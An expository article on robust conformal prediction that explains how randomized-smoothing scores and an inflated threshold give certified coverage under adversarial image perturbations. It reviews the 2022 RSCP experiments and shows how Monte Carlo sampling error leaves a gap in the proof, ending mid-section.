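# Conformal prediction with randomized-smoothing scores: certified coverage under adversarial perturbation

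## Prediction sets, adversarial inputs and Gaussian smoothing

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the right answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. An image classifier ordinarily gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1 and reports the label with the highest score. A conformal procedure uses the same scores to return a prediction set, which may contain one label for an easy photograph and ten for a blurred one. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a bad one, and for any data distribution, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the examples used to calibrate the procedure.

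Adversarial perturbations violate that requirement. These are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make the classifier err. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) showed how to keep the guarantee for every perturbation up to a chosen size. Its method, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), combines conformal prediction with randomized smoothing, which averages a function over random noise so that its value changes slowly as the input changes.

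### Split conformal prediction

RSCP uses split conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled data for calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Full conformal prediction, an older alternative, uses all the data at once but needs far more computation for each new input. The split procedure has four steps.

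1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and train the classifier on the first. Write π_y(x) for the probability that the trained classifier assigns to label y on input x. The second part, n examples that the classifier has never seen, is the calibration set.
2. Choose a non-conformity score S(x, y), a number that is low when label y fits input x well. Compute it for each calibration example, using that example's true label.
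3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold τ. The brackets mean rounding up, and 1 − α is the target coverage, for instance 0.9.
4. For a new input x, return every label y with S(x, y) ≤ τ.

The simplest score for classification is one minus the predicted probability of the label, S(x, y) = 1 − π_y(x). Gendler and colleagues call it HPS, for homogeneous prediction sets. Scores range from 0 to 1, and less probable labels have higher scores.

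Suppose α = 0.2, so the target coverage is 80%, and nine calibration images have HPS scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.91. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.62, and a label enters the prediction set when its predicted probability is at least 0.38. A new image on which the classifier gives cat 0.52, fox 0.40 and dog 0.08 gets the set {cat, fox}. An image with probabilities 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gets an empty set, because its lowest score is 0.70. An empty set always misses the true label, and these misses count toward the 20% that α allows.

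The proof that this procedure works assumes that the nine calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a pack without replacement, even though each card affects the next. Training ended before any of the ten images came in, so the score function is fixed and the scores of their true labels are exchangeable too. Assume for the moment that no two of these scores are equal. The nine calibration scores then divide the number line into ten intervals, and the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to fall in each. Eight of these intervals lie below the threshold, which is the eighth smallest calibration score, so the prediction set contains the true label with probability 8/10.

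For general n, the true label's score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1). Putting k = ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉ gives a coverage of at least 1 − α, which is the theorem:

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X_{n+1}) is the prediction set for the new input and Y_{n+1} its true label. Ties do no harm to this bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that among exchangeable values any given one is at most the k-th smallest with probability at least k divided by their number, whether or not some coincide. Without ties, the rounding in step 3 is the only source of excess, so coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration examples and a target of 90%, it lies between 90% and 90.2%.

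If the calibration set is so small that α is below 1/(n+1), then k exceeds n and there is no k-th smallest score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the threshold to infinity in that case, so the procedure returns every label. The resulting set has perfect coverage but is uninformative. At a 95% coverage target, a finite threshold needs at least 19 calibration examples.

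The probability in the theorem is an average over test inputs and calibration sets, so the coverage from one particular calibration set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this coverage follows a beta distribution, whose standard deviation is about 12 percentage points in the nine-image example and less than one point with a thousand calibration examples and a 90% target. The theorem does not guarantee 90% coverage for each kind of image separately, and no method can guarantee it for each individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

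### Adaptive scores and the use of random numbers

HPS applies one probability cut-off to every image, whether it is easy or hard. According to Angelopoulos and Bates it produces the smallest sets on average, but it covers the hard groups of inputs too rarely and the easy ones more often than necessary. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed a score to even this out. They began with an imaginary classifier that knows the true probability of each label. To reach a coverage of 1 − α on a given image, one would list its labels from most to least likely and add them to the set until their probabilities sum to 1 − α. Their score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), records how far down this list one must go to reach label y:

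S(x, y) = (sum of π_{y′}(x) over all labels y′ more likely than y) + u · π_y(x),

where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the image with cat 0.52, fox 0.40 and dog 0.08, a draw of u = 0.5 gives cat a score of 0.26, fox 0.72 and dog 0.96.

The score includes a random number because a set must include or exclude each label entirely, so its coverage may not match the target exactly. If the most likely label has probability 0.6 and the target is 0.5, a set with that label overshoots and the empty set has zero coverage. Romano and colleagues let the ideal classifier return the empty set with probability 1/6 and the one-label set otherwise, which gives exactly 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. When the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, the APS score of the true label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every image, so a single threshold gives the same coverage on easy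 and hard images. Real classifiers don't predict the true probabilities exactly, and calibration makes up for their errors, at least on average over images.

The rank argument still holds when the score includes a random number, provided that every point is treated alike. If each calibration example and the test example gets its own independent draw of u from the same distribution, the triples (x, y, u) are exchangeable and the score is a fixed function of the triple, so the proof is unchanged. Setting u = 0 on the calibration examples but drawing it at random on test inputs would make the calibration scores and the threshold systematically too low, so the prediction sets would miss the true label too often. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) relies on the same fact for a much noisier score, which averages the classifier's output over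 randomly drawn noise images.

### A test input that somebody has moved

Suppose the user computes the threshold from clean calibration examples, and an adversary then replaces the clean test input X_{n+1} with a nearby input X̃_{n+1}, subject to ‖X̃_{n+1} − X_{n+1}‖₂ ≤ r. The ℓ2 norm ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length, here the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a perturbation of norm 1 can change one pixel value by the full range of 255 brightness levels, a hundred by 25 levels each, or a thousand by 8 levels each.

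Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, call this an evasion attack, to distinguish it from poisoning, where the adversary alters the calibration examples. The evasion adversary tries to push the true label out of the prediction set by raising its non-conformity score above τ, whereas an adversary attacking a plain classifier tries to change the top label.

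The rank argument fails when an adversary perturbs the new image. In the nine-image example, suppose that the true label of the new image is cat, with a clean score of 0.48, well inside the set. A perturbation that lowers the predicted probability of cat from 0.52 to 0.30 raises the score to 0.70, and cat drops out. The new score no longer comes from the same source as the other nine, because someone has deliberately moved it towards the top of the list. The ten gaps are therefore no longer equally likely, and we cannot tell from the nine clean scores how unequal they are. On CIFAR10, a data set of small photographs, Gendler and colleagues saw the coverage of ordinary conformal sets drop from 90% to about 30%.

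They therefore ask for a stronger property, robust coverage. A procedure that returns sets C_r has it when

P( Y_{n+1} ∈ C_r(X̃_{n+1}) ) ≥ 1 − α for every X̃_{n+1} with ‖X̃_{n+1} − X_{n+1}‖₂ ≤ r.

The requirement covers every attack algorithm, including future ones, and must hold for finite n, any data distribution and any classifier. At r = 0 it reduces to the ordinary guarantee. A procedure that always returns all the labels also meets the requirement, so the usefulness of a robust method depends on the size of its sets.

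One way to obtain robust coverage is to make the robust set at every perturbed version of an input contain all the labels in the ordinary set at the clean input. The ordinary set at the clean input includes the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set at the perturbed input does too. Building such a set requires knowing how far a score can rise when the input moves by r, which is hard to determine for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues, reviewing attempts up to 2019, report that bounds on the sensitivity of a whole network tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and that computing the exact sensitivity near a single input is intractable.

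### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by replacing an arbitrary base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. Cohen and colleagues define g(x) as the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel value with standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed smoothing as a provable defence under the name PixelDP, and Li and colleagues had improved the robustness bound. Cohen and colleagues proved the first tight bound.

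The result uses the standard normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse Φ⁻¹ maps a probability back to the corresponding t, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

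Let p be the probability that f returns a given label on x + ε, and let the adversary move x by a vector δ. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the smoothed classifier evaluates f on nearly the same collection of images in both cases. The overlap does not depend on f, even if f changes sharply near x.

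How much can p fall at worst? Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p around x, the one that loses most under the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. It assigns the label to every point whose displacement from x, measured along δ, is at most σΦ⁻¹(p). Along that single direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ, which is why this classifier gives the label with probability exactly p before the shift. The shift carries the cloud a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards the boundary and over it, and the probability drops to

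Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

If a classifier f returns a label with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it still returns that label with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) when the input is shifted by δ. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of norm 0.25, this bound is Φ(1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.78. When there are only two labels, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as the bound exceeds one half, which holds for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), here 0.64. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels or on anything about f beyond p. No tighter bound is possible from this information, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ attains it. A corresponding bound holds for the average under Gaussian noise of any function with values between 0 and 1, including the HPS and APS scores.

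The bound depends on the noise scale σ only through the ratio ‖δ‖₂/σ. In the same example, with p held fixed, the probability can fall to 0.61 at σ = 0.25 but stays at 0.85 or more at σ = 1. However, more noise makes images harder to recognise, so p itself falls. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Only the noisier models could certify large radii, and the best of them certified 12% of the images at radius 3. A network trained only on clean photographs can't be expected to handle heavily corrupted ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ.

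Computing p exactly is infeasible when f is a neural network, because it would require integrating the network's output over all possible noise vectors. Instead, one estimates p by drawing N noise vectors, running the network on each noisy copy of the image and counting the labels. Cohen and colleagues used N = 100,000 for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. They replaced the observed frequency with a lower confidence limit on p, so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying large radii requires a large N. Even if f gives the same label on every noisy copy, 100 copies support a certified radius of only about 1.5σ at that confidence, while 100,000 support about 3.8σ. A conformal method that uses smoothed scores must repeat the sampling at each of the n calibration points and at the test input, and every score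 has some estimation error.

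## The smoothed score and the inflated threshold

RSCP can start from any non-conformity score S(x, y) with values between 0 and 1, which includes HPS and APS. It replaces the score at x by the average score over noisy copies of x, the smoothed score:

s̄(x, y) = E[ S(x + v, y) ].

Here E stands for the average over Gaussian noise v of scale σ. Gendler and colleagues pass the smoothed score through the inverse normal distribution function and use the result as their non-conformity score:

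S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( s̄(x, y) ).

With HPS as the base score, s̄(x, y) is one minus the average probability the classifier gives y over the noisy copies. If that average is 0.52 for cat, the smoothed score of cat is 0.48 and S̃ is about −0.05.

Φ⁻¹ is increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores, and ordinary conformal prediction returns the same sets from s̄ as from S̃. The transformation matters only when an adversary perturbs the input. A perturbation of a given length can raise a value of s̄ near 1/2 substantially, but a value near 0 or 1 only slightly. On the scale of S̃, the largest possible rise is the length of the perturbation divided by σ, whatever the starting score.

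### The largest rise a perturbation can cause

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its value by at most L·d. For every label y, S̃ is 1/σ-Lipschitz in x, whatever classifier the base score uses. The proof finds the base score that a given perturbation δ can raise the most. For a fixed label y, let p be the smoothed score at x and u the unit vector in the direction of δ.

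1. Let H be the half-space of all points x + z with z·u ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p), where z·u is the displacement along δ. Under noise centred on x this displacement is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so a noisy copy of x lands in H with probability exactly p. A score that equals 1 in H and 0 elsewhere therefore has the same smoothed value at x as S does.
2. At each point, divide the probability density of noisy copies of x + δ by the density of noisy copies of x. This ratio is exp( (2 z·δ − ‖δ‖₂²) / 2σ² ), which grows with z·u. There is thus a constant k such that the ratio is at least k inside H and below k outside.
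3. Write 1_H for the half-space score. The product (1_H − S)(ratio − k) is never negative: inside H both factors are at least 0, because S is at most 1, and outside H both are at most 0, because S is at least 0. Now average the product over the noisy copies of x. The terms with k cancel, since 1_H and S both average p there. Multiplying by the ratio turns an average around x into an average around x + δ, so around x + δ the average of 1_H is at least the average of S.
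4. The average of 1_H around x + δ is the probability that v·u + ‖δ‖₂ ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(p), which is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

Hence s̄(x + δ, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ), and applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

S̃(x + δ, y) ≤ S̃(x, y) + ‖δ‖₂/σ.

Swapping x and x + δ gives the bound in the other direction. Steps 2 and 3 are the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, which Cohen and colleagues used for classifiers that return a label. Two papers extended their result to functions with values between 0 and 1. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine et al., 2019) replaces a score of, say, 0.7 with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The averages stay the same, and the coin is a randomised two-label classifier, so a bound for classifiers applies directly.

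Gendler and colleagues rely on the other paper, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019), which bounds the slope of the smoothed function. For σ = 1, a smoothed function with value p at x has slope at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) there, where φ is the standard normal density. The half-space attains this bound. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed function gives a slope of at most 1, or 1/σ for general σ.

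Salman and colleagues also prove a cruder bound without Φ⁻¹, showing that the smoothed value itself is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π)/σ, about 0.80/σ. At ‖δ‖₂/σ = 0.5, this bound allows a rise of 0.40 from any starting point. A threshold of 0.70 would have to rise to 1.10, above every possible score, so the prediction set would contain all labels. The bound through Φ⁻¹ raises the same threshold only to 0.85.

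Like the bound for classifiers, this one is the best possible given only the smoothed value at x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that any two functions with the same smoothed value get the same worst-case bound. A score of 0.70 on every noisy copy gets the same allowance as a score of 1 on 70% of the copies and 0 on the rest, although the constant score could not rise at all. Methods that use more than the mean score exploit this difference.

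### Inflating the threshold

The RSCP algorithm changes the split conformal procedure in two places, the score and the final comparison.

1. Train the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise of scale σ.
2. Compute S̃(X_i, Y_i) for each of the n clean calibration examples.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold τ.
4. For a test input x̃, which an adversary may have moved by up to r, return every label y with S̃(x̃, y) ≤ τ + r/σ.

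In a real program the average over N sampled noise vectors takes the place of the expectation, and the proof below does not account for the sampling error. For the exact expectation, three lines establish robust coverage:

- P( S̃(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − α, by the ordinary conformal theorem, since the clean scores are exchangeable.
- Whenever that event occurs, S̃(X̃_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ S̃(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) + r/σ ≤ τ + r/σ, by the Lipschitz bound.
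- So Y_{n+1} is in C_r(X̃_{n+1}) whenever the ordinary procedure would have covered the clean input, and this has probability at least 1 − α.

According to *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), almost all robust conformal methods that use smoothing share this chain from clean coverage to robust coverage.

Since the Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs of points at once, the coverage guarantee holds even if the adversary uses the classifier, the calibration data, the threshold, σ and the true label to choose the perturbation. Gendler and colleagues state the theorem for any score that can rise by at most a known amount M_r within radius r, and they inflate the threshold to τ + M_r. They use smoothing to obtain this limit, M_r = r/σ, for an arbitrary network. The theorem still needs clean calibration data and a correct value of r. If the perturbation is longer than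 r, the set may miss the true label with probability greater than α.

Their standard setting for small images is r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, so the threshold rises by r/σ = 0.5 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Suppose calibration gives a threshold equivalent to a smoothed score of 0.70. Then Φ⁻¹(0.70) ≈ 0.52, the inflated threshold is 1.02, and Φ(1.02) ≈ 0.85. With HPS, the average probability a label needs over the noisy copies falls from 0.30 to about 0.15. Since the probabilities sum to 1, at most three labels can reach 0.30 and at most six can reach 0.15.

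The nine calibration scores from the earlier example (0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27, 0.40, 0.62 and 0.91) can also serve as smoothed HPS scores. At a target of 80%, the threshold was the eighth score, 0.62, and inflation raises it to 0.79. The cat image had a clean score of 0.48 for its true label. A perturbation of norm 0.125 can raise this to at most Φ(−0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. That score would exclude the cat label from an ordinary prediction set, but the RSCP set still includes it because 0.67 is below 0.79.

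Inflating the threshold also admits wrong labels. The image with average probabilities 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 had an empty set at the old threshold. At the inflated threshold of 0.79, a label needs a probability of about 0.21, so the set has three labels. The procedure cannot detect perturbations, so it applies the inflated threshold to every input.

### Coverage without inflation

A user who prefers smaller sets on clean data and accepts some loss of coverage under attack can keep the smoothed score and leave the threshold at τ. This gives the ordinary 1 − α guarantee on clean inputs. Gendler and colleagues' second theorem gives a lower bound on the coverage that remains when an adversary moves the test input by up to r.

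The derivation runs the Lipschitz bound backwards. If the clean score is at most τ − r/σ, no permitted perturbation can lift it above τ, so

P( S̃(X̃_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ τ ) ≥ P( S̃(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) ≤ τ − r/σ ).

To compute the right-hand side, Gendler and colleagues find the highest level c whose calibration quantile is at most τ − r/σ. This c is the number of calibration scores up to τ − r/σ, divided by n + 1. In the nine-image example, lowering the threshold by 0.5 on the Φ⁻¹ scale takes it from 0.62 to 0.42. Seven of the nine scores lie below 0.42, so c is 7/10, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 70% on coverage under attack, compared with a target of 80%.

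Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a mistake in the last step. The coverage on the left is a fixed average over all calibration sets and test inputs. The level c depends on the calibration set, and another nine images might have given 5/10 or 6/10, so a lucky draw can produce a c above the real coverage. The original proof uses a quantile lemma that holds only for a level fixed before seeing the data. Massena and colleagues describe the error as a kind of overfitting, because the same examples are used to set the threshold and to evaluate it, and they found it again in the 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues. The theorem about the inflated threshold is unaffected, since its level 1 − α is fixed in advance.

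Their repair uses an evaluation set of m labelled examples not used in calibration. An example passes if its true label would stay in the prediction set under the worst permitted perturbation, which for a smoothed score means S̃ ≤ τ − r/σ. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, so a standard lower confidence limit applies. If 850 of 1,000 examples pass at a chosen radius, coverage under attack is at least about 83%, with 95% confidence. Massena and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for all radii at once, using a stricter confidence level at each radius.

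The error in the 2022 figures is probably small, because Gendler and colleagues calibrated on at least 5,000 images, and with that many the count varies little from one draw to the next.

### Choosing the noise scale

The coverage theorem holds for every σ, so σ affects only the size of the sets. A larger σ reduces the shift r/σ, but the classifier must then classify noisier images, and its scores for the true label rise. Gendler and colleagues measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers at several values of σ, using the same σ in training and testing. The table lists those accuracies with the shift at r = 0.125 and its effect on a smoothed-score threshold of 0.70. In practice, the threshold before inflation would also rise with σ.

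| σ | Shift r/σ | A threshold of 0.70 becomes | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 2 | 0.994 | 87.13% | 68.96% |
| 0.125 | 1 | 0.936 | 81.69% | 67.84% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.847 | 75.19% | 65.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.781 | 63.84% | 57.34% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.742 | 47.99% | 44.41% |

At the smallest σ, the classifier is accurate, but the inflated threshold admits almost every label to the prediction set. The inflation enlarges the set very little at the largest σ, but the classifier is then wrong on more than half of the images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the prediction sets were smallest when r/σ was one half and grew as the ratio moved in either direction. Gendler and colleagues therefore adopted the rule σ = 2r, which also worked well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and with both base scores.

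Under this rule the shift is 0.5 at every radius. Protecting against larger perturbations then reduces accuracy, because σ has to grow in proportion to r. One can instead choose the σ that gives the smallest prediction sets, but should do so on data outside the calibration set, because the rank argument requires a score function that does not depend on the calibration examples.

### Training on noisy images

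The coverage theorem holds for any classifier, so a network trained only on clean photographs would still give valid sets, but they would be too large to be of much use. When Gendler and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.125, the sets contained nine of the ten labels on average.

This noise moves an image far from anything in an ordinary training set. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so a noise vector typically has length about σ√3072. For σ = 0.25 that is about 14, more than a hundred times the perturbation of 0.125 that the method defends against. Cohen and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise in so many dimensions puts almost no probability near its centre, so noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones. The network's probabilities for the true label are unreliable on noisy images, which raises the calibration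 scores and therefore the threshold.

The noise training that Cohen and colleagues used fixes most of this. Salman and colleagues' stronger method also trains on adversarial examples, generated by running an attack called SmoothAdv against the smoothed classifier. Gendler and colleagues tested a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, using the smoothed score without inflating the threshold. It gave smaller sets than plain noise training, but its coverage under attack was still slightly below 90%, even though training used the same r and σ as the attack.

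### The 2022 experiments

Gendler and colleagues ran their main comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (10, 100 and 1,000 classes). The classifiers were residual networks trained on the full training sets. They used Cohen and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and trained their own for CIFAR-100. They split the remaining images (10,000 for each CIFAR set and 50,000 for ImageNet) at random into equal halves for calibration and testing, and repeated the split 50 times. The target coverage was 90%. The perturbation radius r was 0.125 on the CIFAR sets and 0.25 on ImageNet, with σ = 2r throughout.

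They attacked every test image. Against ordinary conformal prediction they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image in small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it strays further than r from the original. Against the smoothed methods they used SmoothAdv, a version of PGD adapted to classifiers that average over noise. With the HPS base score, the sets contained the true label at these rates:

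| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 27.27% | 29.24% | 38.02% |
| Smoothed score, threshold not inflated | 86.78% | 87.10% | 88.12% |
| RSCP | slightly above 90% | slightly above 90% | slightly above 90% |

On CIFAR-10 the coverage of the ordinary sets was almost the same as the accuracy of the attacked classifier, 26.7%. The network is correct on about 90% of clean images, so at a 90% target most of its sets presumably hold a single label and miss the true label whenever the top prediction is wrong. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the attacked classifier was correct on 12% and 20% of the images, and the extra labels in the sets included the true label for some of the rest.

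Smoothing the score raised coverage by 50 to 60 percentage points, and inflating the threshold added the last two or three. The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, though, because the smoothed methods also used a network trained on noisy images, while ordinary conformal prediction used one trained on clean images. The figures of 87% and 88% are also specific to SmoothAdv. The lower bound from the second theorem was below them in every case, and Gendler and colleagues think a better attack on the smoothed score could close part of the gap.

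Methods with higher coverage also gave larger sets. The smoothed score gave larger sets than ordinary conformal prediction because noise training had made the classifier less accurate, and RSCP gave larger sets still. APS produced larger sets than HPS but spread its coverage more evenly across classes. Under attack on CIFAR-10, APS covered all ten classes at similar rates, whereas HPS fell below the target on several. Replacing the residual network with DenseNet or VGG changed the coverage little, although VGG gave larger sets, especially on CIFAR-100.

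Gendler and colleagues also compared RSCP with a 2020 method by Cauchois and colleagues, which estimates from the data how far the test distribution may have drifted and raises the threshold accordingly. With a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on clean or lightly noised images, that method missed the target coverage under attack, as expected, since the calibration data contained no adversarial examples. With a classifier trained at σ = 0.25, both methods reached the target, though Cauchois and colleagues' method had no guarantee of doing so. RSCP's prediction sets were smaller with the HPS score and the same size with APS.

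Averaging over noise makes RSCP slower than ordinary conformal prediction. With all noisy copies in a single batch, RSCP took 0.03 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card of the time, compared with 0.02 for ordinary conformal prediction. On ImageNet it took 0.44 seconds, compared with 0.10.

On clean test images, the smoothed score without inflation gave the intended 90% coverage. RSCP gave higher coverage, with sets about as large as under attack. Gendler and colleagues suggest running a detector of adversarial inputs first and using RSCP only on the images it flags. This would reduce the average set size, but the guarantee would depend on how often the detector fails, because adversarial images it missed would get the ordinary threshold.

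## Why sampling error breaks the proof

The RSCP theorem concerns exact smoothed scores. The algorithm that Gendler and colleagues published replaces s̄(x, y) with the Monte Carlo score

ŝ(x, y) = (1/N) · ( S(x + v_1, y) + … + S(x + v_N, y) )

where v_1, …, v_N are the sampled noise vectors. It then returns every label with Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x̃, y)) ≤ τ̂ + r/σ, where τ̂ is the usual quantile of the calibration scores, also computed from Monte Carlo averages. In the 2022 experiments N was 256 on the two CIFAR sets. On ImageNet it was 64, because the graphics card had too little memory for more.

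### The missing steps

With Monte Carlo scores, the algorithm still covers clean test images with probability at least 1 − α, even at N = 1. The rank argument allows random scores as long as the program treats every image alike, and Yan and colleagues prove that fresh, independent noise for each image meets this condition. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well ŝ estimates s̄. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that even purely random scores would give valid sets, though large ones.

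The trouble starts when an adversary replaces x by x̃. The proof then needs a limit on ŝ(x̃, y) in terms of ŝ(x, y), the score that the clean image would have received. The only known link between the two runs through the exact scores:

1. From ŝ(x, y) to s̄(x, y). The gap is the sampling error at the clean image.
2. From s̄(x, y) to s̄(x̃, y). The Lipschitz bound limits this change to r/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale.
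3. From s̄(x̃, y) to ŝ(x̃, y). The gap is the sampling error at the perturbed image.

The 2022 proof contains only the middle step. Sampling errors in the steps before and after it can push the perturbed score above the inflated threshold, even when the clean score was below the original threshold.

The Lipschitz bound does not carry over to the sample average. For a fixed list of noise vectors, ŝ is an average of N shifted copies of the base score, and it can jump wherever one of those copies jumps. Suppose the base score equals 1 within a tiny distance of the 256 points x̃ + v_j and 0 elsewhere. Its smoothed score is practically 0 at every input, but its Monte Carlo score at x̃ is 1 if the program happens to draw those 256 vectors. An adversary who knows the noise could search for such an x̃, so it is unsafe to reuse one list of noise vectors for all test images. *One Sample is Enough to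 Make Conformal Prediction Robust* notes that an adversary can break its method's coverage if the noise is fixed. The exact theorem holds even if the adversary knows everything, but any guarantee for the Monte Carlo version has to assume that the adversary chooses the perturbation without knowing the test noise.

Randomized smoothing methods usually handle sampling error by putting a confidence bound around each estimate, as Cohen and colleagues did for classifiers. Yan and colleagues explain that this is awkward in conformal prediction because the threshold depends on every calibration score, so all the bounds must hold at once. With 10,000 calibration examples and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the probability that they all hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Raising that probability enough would require a much smaller calibration set or a much higher confidence level for each score,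 and either could make the prediction sets considerably larger.

### A constructed failure

A gap in a proof need not mean that the algorithm ever fails. The following example, constructed for the purpose, shows that it can.

Suppose there are two labels, cat and dog, separated by a flat boundary. Every cat lies 3.43σ from the boundary on one side, and every dog lies 3.43σ from it on the other. The classifier gives probability 1 to the label for the side an image is on, so it classifies every image correctly. With HPS as the base score, the true label scores 0 on the correct side and 1 on the wrong side, so its score is the indicator of a half-space. A noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability 0.0003, so every true label has the same clean smoothed score, 0.0003. Let N = 256, n = 1,000, r/σ = 0.5 and the target coverage be 90%.

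- The Monte Carlo score of a clean image is exactly 0 when none of its 256 noisy copies crosses the boundary. This has probability 0.9997^256, or about 93%.
- The threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores. About 926 of them are 0, give or take 8, so the 901st is almost always 0 as well.
- On the Φ⁻¹ scale this threshold is Φ⁻¹(0) = −∞. Adding 0.5 to −∞ leaves −∞, so the inflation has no effect.
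- The adversary moves the test image by r straight towards the boundary. Its smoothed score rises to Φ(−3.43 + 0.5) ≈ 0.0017.
- The true label enters the set only if all 256 noisy copies of the perturbed image stay on the correct side. This has probability (1 − 0.0017)^256, or about 65%.

Coverage under attack is therefore about 65% instead of 90%, and the set is empty the other 35% of the time. With exact smoothed scores, the threshold would be −3.43 and the inflated threshold −2.93. The inflated threshold equals the perturbed score, so RSCP would always cover the true label. Ordinary conformal prediction without smoothing would also always cover it, because the perturbed image is still on the correct side of the boundary.

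This example is special in several ways. All images have the same smoothed score, so their Monte Carlo scores differ only because of sampling. The score is a half-space, the only shape for which a perturbation can raise the score as much as the Lipschitz bound allows. The threshold is at the far end of the scale, where Φ⁻¹ turns a small error in ŝ into a huge one. An implementation that replaced averages of 0 with, say, 1/512 would have a finite threshold and cover about 99% of the attacked images.

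Real image classifiers are far from these conditions. For a smoothed score of 0.70 and N = 256, the standard error on the Φ⁻¹ scale is at most about 0.08, compared with an inflation of 0.5. At a smoothed score of 0.0003, it is roughly 1, twice the inflation. The CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 is wrong on a quarter of the images, so a threshold that covers 90% of them cannot be near 0. Smoothed scores also vary widely across images, so sampling error moves some images above the threshold and others below it, and the two effects largely cancel.

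### Exact, asymptotic and finite-sample validity

The guarantee is easy to misread, partly because the method has two sample sizes. Gendler and colleagues call it finite-sample, and in their theorem this refers to n, the number of calibration examples. The theorem proves exact validity for every n, but only for an ideal procedure that uses the true expectation as the score.

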